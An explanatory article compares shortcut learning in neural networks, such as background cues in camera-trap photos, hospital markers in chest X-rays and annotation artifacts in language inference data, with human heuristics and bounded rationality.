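# Shortcut learning in neural networks compared with human shortcuts in perception and reasoning

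## What a shortcut is and what it can save

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a learning system to solve a task with a rule that does well on data like its training data but fails when conditions change. Researchers use the term mostly for neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. A network that appears to recognise cows may be responding to the grass they usually stand on. People take shortcuts too, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds plausible, but their shortcuts often differ from those of networks. One explanation is that each system falls back on whatever is easiest for it. To test that explanation, researchers need a definition of a shortcut that applies to both people and machines, and an account of what is easy for each.

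### Rules that fit and rules that generalise

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as one kind of decision rule. A decision rule is any relation between inputs and outputs, such as one that assigns a category to every picture. Their classification of these rules depends on how networks learn and how developers check them. Training by gradient descent starts from random parameters. The network labels some examples, a loss function turns the mismatch with the correct labels into a single number, and an optimiser makes a small change to each parameter to lower that number. This cycle repeats many times. Gradient descent has no information about why a label is correct, and it lowers the loss in any way the parameters allow.

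Developers normally check the result by holding back a random part of the data before training and measuring accuracy on it afterwards. Because the split is random, the held-back examples differ from the training examples only by chance. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data.

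Geirhos and colleagues show the difference with a toy problem. They trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to sort the pictures by position.

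At least three rules would have passed the i.i.d. test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels. Counting pixels would have worked because the moons were smaller than the stars. The table shows how these three rules and two worse ones would perform.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Positions changed | Sizes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" whenever a white pixel appears | fails | fails | fails | fails |
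| Recall each training picture individually | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by position | works | works | fails | works |
| Count white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works | works |

The table's rows follow the taxonomy from top to bottom. Most possible rules fail even on the training data. Some rules solve the training data and nothing else, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. A smaller set, which includes shortcuts and the intended rule, also handles new data of the same kind. Only the intended rule also passes all the out-of-distribution tests. The last two columns show a practical difficulty with these tests. Changing the positions does not expose the pixel-counting rule, and changing the sizes does not expose the position rule. An out-of-distribution test catches only the shortcuts that its designers thought of or happened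 to break.

Shape was the intended feature, but the training pictures did not favour it. Position, white area and shape gave the same label on every picture, so a network that used any of them could reach the same low loss. More pictures with the same arrangement would not have helped. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) make the general point that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which of them the optimiser finds.

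The network's design helps explain why it relied on position. It was fully connected, meaning it had a separate weight for every pixel. A single weighted sum is then enough for the position rule: add the brightness in the two quarters of the picture where stars appear, subtract the brightness in the other two, and answer "star" if the result is positive. No single weighted sum can recognize a star's outline wherever it appears. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the position shortcut. A different rule would then have been the easy one to learn from the same pictures and labels.

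### Whose intention counts

The definition of a shortcut depends on the rule that people intend a network to learn. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, writing that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". The intended rule is also usually impossible to write down, which is why developers have networks learn from examples. A good out-of-distribution test still needs an intended answer. If a network trained on photographs were tested on white noise, the data would differ from its training data, but no answer would be right.

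Researchers do not agree on what makes a feature the wrong one to use. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 machine-learning papers, analysed 65 of them closely, and found four standards for the correlations a model should rely on: they must be relevant to the task, hold up on unseen data, be ones a human would use, or do no harm. Statisticians use a fifth standard, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. These standards can conflict. In Bell and Wang's example, the range of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so neither causes the other. Yet a model that predicted the tide from the brightness of the night might do fairly well, and would probably continue to.

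A study that compares networks with people cannot define the intended rule as whatever people do, because then people could never take a shortcut and every departure from human behavior by a network would count as one. The experimenter has to base the rule on something else, such as what defines the category or what follows logically from the premises, and hold people and networks to it equally. Geirhos and colleagues add that human practice is sometimes the wrong target. In medicine, for example, one may want a system that does better than people.

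### Rats and examinations

Animals also learn rules that nobody intended. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because the rat's retina supports only crude colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent colour discrimination disappeared. Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning. The story comes from a personal communication to one of Geirhos's co-authors in the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

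Their other parallel is the student who learns a chapter by rote and does well on a multiple-choice exam, better than a classmate who tried to understand it. Educational researchers call this surface learning. Scouller (1998), in *The influence of assessment method on students' learning approaches*, surveyed 206 second-year education students whose course had both an assignment essay and a multiple-choice exam. The students reported more surface learning for the exam and more deep learning for the essay. They tended to do worse on the exam if they used deep strategies for it, and worse on the essay if they used surface strategies. Like position in the stars and moons example, rote learning worked better on one test than on the other.

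The study relies on students' own reports and on correlations, and the format of the questions may not be the whole cause. In *The Influence of Assessment on Student Learning* (2000), Scouller compared coursework essays with multiple-choice, short-answer and essay examinations. Every kind of examination, including the essay, was associated with more surface learning than coursework was. Students who preferred coursework complained that the examination left too little time and rewarded memory. These findings are in tension with the suggestion by Geirhos and colleagues that essay questions would discourage surface learning. Unlike the rats and the star-and-moon network, which had no way to know what anyone wanted, a student usually knows that the teacher wants understanding and may still decide that memorising is a better use of time.

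In all these cases the answers were right, but the observer guessed wrongly about the method. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against crediting a machine with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result. They modelled this rule on one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan set out in 1903 for the study of animals.

### Heuristics and the price of thinking

A heuristic is a simple rule that saves effort. We judge it by how accurate it is for the effort it takes, whether or not anybody had another rule in mind, whereas we judge a shortcut against an intended rule. The same behaviour can be both. Learning by rote is a shortcut from the teacher's point of view, but it may be a good heuristic for a student facing a particular examination.

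The second standard goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all his options, ranks all their outcomes and can calculate which is best. Simon found no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have, and treated the limits of the mind as constraints on the problem, just like the limits of the surroundings. In one of his examples, a house seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes an offer that meets it. In chess, Simon estimated, eight further moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a clearly won position and checking the replies that might spoil it, he analysed two middle-game positions with fewer than 100 variations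 each. He introduced the name "bounded rationality" for this programme in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Bounded Rationality* (Wheeler, 2024).

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe how the idea then split. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman catalogued the errors that fast, fallible heuristics produce. Gerd Gigerenzer and others studied how simple heuristics do well with little information by exploiting the structure of natural environments. Meanwhile, researchers in artificial intelligence asked which program performs best on a given piece of limited hardware. Lieder and Griffiths apply that last question to the human mind. For a given problem, they assume a set of mental operations and how much of the mind's limited resources each one uses, then derive the strategy that best balances performance against resource use.

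Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the objective in compact form. Classical rationality chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility. The resource-rational agent chooses a computation *c*, a way of working out what to do, so as to reach

$$\max_{c}\left(\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x\mid a)}\,u(x)\;-\;\mathrm{cost}(c)\right)$$

Here *u(x)* is the value of outcome *x*, and *p<sub>c</sub>(x|a)* is the computation's estimate of the probability of *x* after action *a*. Suppose a careful method is right 95% of the time and takes 10 points of effort, while a quick one is right 85% of the time and takes 2. If a correct answer earns 100 points, the careful method yields 85 on average, after subtracting effort, and the quick one 83. If a correct answer earns 50, the careful method yields 37.5 and the quick one 40.5, so the quick method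 becomes the better choice. The quick method is also better if the reward stays at 100 but the careful method takes 15 points of effort. An experimenter who can change how much effort a computation takes can therefore test whether behaviour changes accordingly.

People need not solve this equation in their heads. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it beforehand, and say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Some results conflict with the idea that the mind is lazy. When people judge the direction of moving dots, for example, they gather more evidence than the known optimal trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

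### Four costs

The word "cost" covers at least four things that a shortcut might save, and people and networks pay for them differently.

A learner first has to find a feature. For a network, this takes examples and training steps, and how many depends on the feature's availability, the theorists' term for how easily a given learner can extract it, as distinct from how reliably it predicts the label. Developers can often buy more data, but Griffiths points out that whatever a person learns has to come from well under a million hours of experience. The language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which he compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. People make up for the shortage with strong prior assumptions about what is worth learning, some of which evolution supplied.

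A shortcut can also save effort at the moment of decision. A person who glances at an outline instead of examining it closely, or accepts an argument without checking each step, saves time and attention. An ordinary image network does the same amount of arithmetic on every picture, whichever feature it uses, so a shortcut saves it no computation after training. A shortcut can save computation in language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, because longer chains take more.

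Shortcuts can also save memory, and Griffiths gives the Rubik's cube as an example. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves because researchers have worked out the shortest paths and stored them in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit into a short booklet. Using more moves to save memory is sensible for a person.

Finally, humans and networks face different consequences for errors. Griffiths remarks that humans who needed thousands of examples to learn to recognise a tiger would not have survived. The loss function penalises a network only for errors on training examples, so a shortcut that labels all of these correctly incurs no penalty. When the shortcut fails later, the users bear the consequences.

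This last difference limits how far the resource-rational objective applies to networks. That objective subtracts a penalty for computation from the value of the result, and standard training normally has no such penalty. If networks favour easy features, it must be because gradient descent first reaches rules that use them, an effect theorists study as simplicity bias, and not because those features save computation when the network answers.

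How easy a shortcut is therefore always depends on the system using it. Geirhos and colleagues compare this with speech. Speakers tend to save effort, for example by saying "plane" instead of "airplane", but how much effort a word takes depends on its length, the anatomy of the speech organs and the language the speaker already knows. For a network, they list four influences on what is easy to learn: the architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. They also write that deep networks always learn the easiest possible solution. That claim is hard to refute as it stands, because any rule a network learns could be called the easiest. Resource-rational analysis runs the same risk, since researchers who can adjust the assumed effort after seeing the behaviour can make many strategies look optimal. Both explanations need a measure of effort that does not come from the choice they are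 meant to explain.

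## Background cues in photographs, hospital scans and sound recordings

The experimenters could see the shortcut in the star-and-moon pictures because they had drawn the pictures. Ordinary data contain shortcuts that nobody planned. Photographs show animals in particular vegetation, X-rays carry traces of a hospital's equipment, and sound recordings pick up background noise. Researchers have tested trained networks in new places and on objects cut out of their surroundings, and found that some use such cues.

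### Animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with the example of a commercial image-tagging service that identified cows on an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence. For cows by the sea, it returned labels such as "beach" and "water", and in one picture it did not detect an animal.

Three pictures are only anecdotal evidence, so Beery and colleagues measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or movement. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. They used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a network on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures taken on other days by the same cameras and on pictures from nine cameras it had never seen. Because all the cameras were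 in one region, the species stayed the same while the scenery changed.

The network misclassified 19.06% of the animal pictures from familiar cameras and 41.04% of those from new ones. More training pictures from the same places would not have helped much. In a variant of the experiment, accuracy at new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

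It is less clear how much of this failure comes from the background. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error halved, to 8.14% at familiar cameras and 19.56% at new ones, but the network still made more than twice as many mistakes at new cameras. Lighting, the distance to the animal and the angle of the camera also differ from place to place, and cropping does not remove these differences. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) write that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region, which they blame on species the network has never seen as well as changed backgrounds. The problem is still open, and *WildIng* (2026), a model meant to recognise wildlife across regions, uses the 2018 photographs as a test alongside pictures from the African savanna.

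### Exchanging the background on purpose

To isolate the effect of the background, an experimenter has to change it and keep the object. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs commonly used to train image networks. They grouped some of its categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images. In one set of pictures, the background came from an image of the same class, and in a second set it came from an image of a random class. Both sets have the same cutting and pasting flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the network depends on a background that matches the object.

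The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with the objects removed. These networks classified ordinary photographs with around 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for random guessing. Their most quoted figure, 87.5%, is a worst case. It is the share of objects for which they could find at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. Failures are much less common when backgrounds are not chosen to cause them.

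Xiao and colleagues found that the networks that did best on ordinary test pictures tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, which is evidence against the idea that better scores come from better shortcuts. Training on pictures with random backgrounds reduced dependence on the background and raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points, but the resulting network did worse on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

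Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds that gives exact control over how well the background predicts the label. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (lakes and oceans) or land (forests). They labelled each bird by its species, counting gulls, pelicans, ducks and similar species as waterbirds and all others as landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

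With ordinary training, the network reached 97.3% average accuracy on new pictures, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Its accuracy on the training pictures was 100%, even for the rare combinations, but what it learned from those did not carry over to new pictures of the same kind.

When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network's average accuracy was 93.8%, but its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 6.7%. A rule that used only the background would score 95% and 0%, so at this stage the network was relying almost entirely on the scenery. It did so even though the bird was the more reliable guide, so the scenery must have been easier for this network to use. One possible reason is that scenery fills more of the picture than the bird does. Another is that the network had already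 been trained on ImageNet, which may have made it readier to use scenery. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

Sagawa and colleagues tested a repair on the same data set by changing the training so that it lowered the loss on whichever group was doing worst. Together with a strong penalty on large parameters, this raised accuracy on the worst group to 84.6%. The method requires the developer to know the shortcut in advance, because someone must sort the training pictures into groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reported that most existing repair methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the rare group changed.

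Newer networks still depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, placed objects on 1,137 backgrounds and varied how much the object differed from what the background would normally contain. They measured this distance by comparing the weights that trained networks use to recognise each category and averaging the result over ten networks. They tested 35 models, from older convolutional networks to vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information across them. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in every model, by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on pictures paired with text, followed the same trend.

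The models' accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower when objects appeared on plain backgrounds than in the original photographs, so the models rely mainly on the object. But when shown only the background, six representative models still chose the exact category 13.3% of the time, out of a thousand categories.

Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal representations of several vision transformers. In some wrong answers, many patches indicated the correct object, but the final summary that produces the answer did not. A rule that used the patches to choose between the two leading answers raised one model's accuracy by 5.7 points, although this was measured on the same pictures used to choose the rule's settings. In these errors, at least, the network had extracted information about the object but did not use it in its answer. The steady decline also depends on how distance is measured.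 The curves looked different when Bersch and colleagues measured distance by the categories' names or their place in a dictionary-like hierarchy. Some backgrounds, mostly scenes of human environments, made distant objects easier to recognise.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Background cues can also make a medical system look much better than it is. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Reports mentioned signs of pneumonia for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but for only 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

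They scored their networks by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

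When the two hospitals were scored separately, the same network reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. It did better on the combined set because there it could gain from telling the hospitals apart. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score 0.861 without using any information about the lungs.

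Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. The token was not essential, since on average nearly three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Networks could also distinguish images from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one kind of image was stored with its colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

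A network can identify the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia network did so. Zech and colleagues therefore varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, changing only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
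|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and, generally, the worse it did on images from elsewhere. When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the two scores were almost the same. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue and that doing so hurt its performance elsewhere. The size of the effect is less certain, because the Indiana data contained only 39 images with pneumonia. In the natural data, networks trained at one hospital did about as well on the Indiana images as on images from their own hospital, and the network trained on both hospitals' data did better in Indiana than either of them. Pooling the data improved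 performance, but by much less than the score on images from the training hospitals suggested.

A shortcut can also work at more than one hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so many X-rays with that diagnosis show one. Zech and colleagues warned that a network could learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients, for whom detection matters most. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested this on two large public collections and found that leaving out the images with drains lowered performance. Since hospitals everywhere use drains, testing at a second hospital might not have exposed the problem.

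### The COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020 many teams announced networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed an extreme form of the hospital problem in the data used for these networks. Images with COVID-19 came from one source and images without it from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

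They rebuilt such a data set from 408 positive images, mostly figures from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. A network that did very well on new images from these sources lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spain. They then trained a network on the Spanish data instead and found the same pattern. Both kinds of Spanish image came from the same region, but from different hospitals and periods.

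DeGrave and colleagues tried to rule out some of the possible explanations for this kind of drop. Simpler networks did not generalise any better, so the size of the network did not explain it. The two sources might also have used different standards for a positive case, since a published figure is likely to show visible disease, while a laboratory test can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

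DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues the network used. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to an answer, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and other annotations, and the edges of the image. Such maps are only suggestive, so the researchers trained a second type of network to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also gained or lost markers and changed at the borders. Finally, the researchers edited images directly. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the network's answer toward the class each marker came from, more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image, a position more typical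 of the source of the positive images, raised the network's estimate that the patient had COVID-19.

The altered images show that the network could have learned genuine signs in the lungs, but they do not prove that the markers were easier for it to extract. In these data an image's source predicted its label perfectly, while signs of disease in the lungs are sometimes absent, so even a learner with no preference for easy features would have had reason to use the markers. In Waterbirds the spurious feature predicted the label less well than the genuine one, so the network's early reliance on it is better evidence about which features are easy to learn.

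DeGrave and colleagues add that good results on external data can also mislead. In both the original and external data, networks could detect a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use it and still pass the external test.

Later researchers have tried to find such cues before anyone trains a diagnostic system. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative images in a data set, that property is a possible shortcut. The researchers tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays and found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection put together by computer scientists,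 but neither in the three collections curated by medical professionals.

One of the clean collections was BIMCV, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positive images. The results are compatible because DeGrave and colleagues took their negatives from a different archive, and because a detective finds only the property it was built to find. Out-of-distribution tests have a similar limit. Collecting more images is not a reliable remedy either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which describes free software for checking X-ray collections before training.

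### Applause, laughter and ticking clocks

Researchers can test several natural cues in the same way with sound recordings. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) paired each of five sounds to be recognised with another sound that often occurs alongside it. For example, they trained one network on clips of applause that also contained laughter, and another on clips of applause without laughter. In each training set, the clips of the other four sounds did not contain the companion sound. Each class had 500 clips, a tenth of them for testing.

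The score in the table is the average of how often the network recognised the target sound and how often it correctly rejected clips of other sounds. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Target and companion | Trained without, tested without | Trained without, tested with | Trained with, tested with | Trained with, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
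| Dog and clock | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| Bird and wind | 0.762 | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car and male speech | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.579 |

Four of the five networks trained with a companion sound did significantly worse when it was missing, and the network for liquids did little better than guessing. The dog network's performance did not change significantly (p = 0.433), so it had not learned to use the clock in every dog training clip as a shortcut. The companion was equally reliable in all five cases, and only the sounds differed. Perhaps a bark is easier to pick out than a tick, but Bolaños and colleagues did not measure how easily their network extracts either sound.

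The clips with and without a companion are different recordings, and some may be easier than others. The networks in the second column provide a check because they had no chance to learn the shortcut. The bird network in that column scored 0.083 higher on the windy clips than on the others, so differences between the recordings may account for nearly half of the 0.176 fall in the other bird network. For applause, the same correction increases the fall of 0.075, so the shortcut's effect was probably larger than that.

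Bolaños and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could discover the shortcuts without knowing the pairs. They muted short stretches of each clip to find the moments that affected the classifier's answer, had six audio-language models describe those moments, and kept the descriptions that at least three models agreed on. These descriptions included "laughter" for the applause network and speech for the car and liquid networks. The only description for the bird network was "continuous sound", and none for the dog network involved clocks.

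### What people do with a scene

People also use surroundings to recognize objects. In *The Effects of Contextual Scenes on the Identification of Objects*, Stephen Palmer (1975) showed people a scene, such as a kitchen, and then briefly flashed a picture of a single object. They correctly named objects that fit the scene, such as a loaf of bread, about 80% of the time, and objects that did not, such as a mailbox, about 40% of the time. Out-of-place objects were especially hard to name when they were shaped like something the scene would contain, as a mailbox can be shaped like a loaf.

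Davenport and Potter (2004), in *Scene Consistency in Object and Background Perception*, showed people colour photographs in which the object either suited its background or did not. Each picture appeared for 80 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that cut off further processing. People named objects more accurately on suitable backgrounds, and named backgrounds more accurately when the object suited them.

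Psychologists disagree about whether the scene changes what people see or only what they guess. Someone who glimpses a kitchen and an oblong blur will reasonably guess "bread". Hollingworth and Henderson (1998), in *Does Consistent Scene Context Facilitate Object Perception?*, asked people to choose between two objects that suited the scene equally well or equally badly, so knowing the scene could not help them guess. People were then no better at identifying objects that suited the scene than objects that did not.

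Guessing an object from its scene is a good heuristic, but it rarely overrides a clear view of the object. Suppose loaves are 50 times as common in kitchens as mailboxes. If a glimpse fits a mailbox 5 times better than a loaf, the loaf is still ten times as likely. If a clear look fits the mailbox 1,000 times better, the mailbox is 20 times as likely. The scene matters most when the view is poor, and people can usually improve the view by looking again. The biologists who label camera-trap pictures do this when an animal is too hard to identify in one frame. They go to a clearer frame from the same sequence and follow the movement back.

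Networks also combine object and scene, and evidence from Bersch and colleagues suggests that they give the object more weight. But a network can misname a clearly visible object on a strange background even with a full view of the picture, whereas psychologists usually get people to make this mistake by showing them the picture only briefly. The size of this difference is uncertain because Beery and colleagues had no human score for single camera-trap frames, and Bersch and colleagues have not checked their scale of distance against human judgments of similarity.

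The hospital cases are even harder to compare with human behaviour. A doctor who knows that a third of the X-rays on her ward show signs of pneumonia is right to expect it more often there, and radiologists normally interpret an image together with the patient's history. They also already know that pneumonia affects the lungs. The networks had only images and labels, and the labels were correlated with the hospital. A person with no medical training, learning from the same files, might well have noticed the metal token before anything about the lungs.

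## Audits of language inference datasets and the models trained on them

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Some datasets for this task contain cues to the answers because the people who wrote the sentences fell into habits that saved them work, whereas the metal token in the X-rays was a by-product of hospital routine.

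Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" should be labeled a contradiction. Nobody could know that from the hypothesis alone, since pets often sit on couches. The task is meant to require comparing the two sentences, so a system that never reads the premise should do little better than guess.

### Guessing the label without the premise

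Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran a partial-input test on two large datasets. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a collection of single words and neighbouring word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. In SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 570,000 pairs with photo captions as premises, the classifier chose the right label for 67.0% of the test hypotheses. The majority baseline, which always gives the most common label, scores 34.3%. In MultiNLI, whose premises come from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone speech, the classifier reached 53.9% on the kinds of text it had trained on and 52.3% on other kinds, compared with a baseline of about 35%.

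At the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote them | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | Crowd workers wrote them | 55.5 | 35.5 |
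| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | Crowd workers wrote them | 55.2 | 35.2 |
| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | School science questions and their answers | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | A program put paraphrases into the premise | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun in the premise | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
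| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The network beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets, by a wide margin on the two written by crowd workers. Its other successes had different causes. General knowledge is enough to reject an SPR hypothesis such as "The campaign was sentient". Poliak and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of bias, because knowledge of the world is part of understanding language. In FN+, many automatic replacements produced ungrammatical sentences. In hand-checked samples, 88% of the hypotheses that the network correctly accepted were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly rejected.

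### How writers' habits became cues

The workers who wrote SNLI saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues found traces of these examples throughout the data. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most closely tied to entailment, and neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or a cause, as the stick sentence does.

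The remaining cues also seem to be ways to finish quickly. A worker can write an entailed hypothesis by making the premise vaguer, for example by changing "guitar" to "instrument", or by deleting words. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. For a contradiction, a worker can add a negation or say that someone is sleeping, because the photographs mostly show people doing things. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 hypotheses with the word "Nobody", all of them contradictions, and 108 with "sleeping", 88% of them contradictions. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) also examined short phrases in SNLI. It found that 97.5% of the hypotheses with a phrase like "dog is sleeping" were contradictions, and 96.4% of those with "in this picture" were entailments.

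These hypotheses may all be correct. Each worker could write a correct sentence with little effort, and the task gave them no reason to vary their method. The cue appears only across the collection, because many workers saved effort in the same way. Their heuristic gave the networks a possible shortcut. Nobody watched the workers write, so this account of their motives is inferred from the text, but it is plausible because it fits the instructions.

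Different language models also seem to produce similar patterns when they write inference data. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI.

### Using the cue or only being able to

A classifier can label 67% of SNLI test pairs correctly without the premise, so the dataset contains a shortcut, but models that read both sentences may not use it. Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs that they do by dividing the test pairs into easy ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of the three leading models they tested that read both sentences got 93.4% of the easy SNLI pairs right and 72.7% of the hard ones.

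Later models also scored lower on hard pairs than on easy ones. Liu and colleagues defined hard pairs more strictly, as those in which every telltale phrase in the hypothesis suggests the wrong label. BERT, a network that learns from a very large amount of ordinary text before training on the task, scored 98.2% on the easy pairs and 71.2% on the hard ones. Its successor RoBERTa scored 98.9% and 75.8%. The gap suggests that the phrases helped the models, though hard pairs may also need closer reading for other reasons. A model that only followed the phrases would have got almost none of the hard pairs right, so both networks must have used the premise most of the time.

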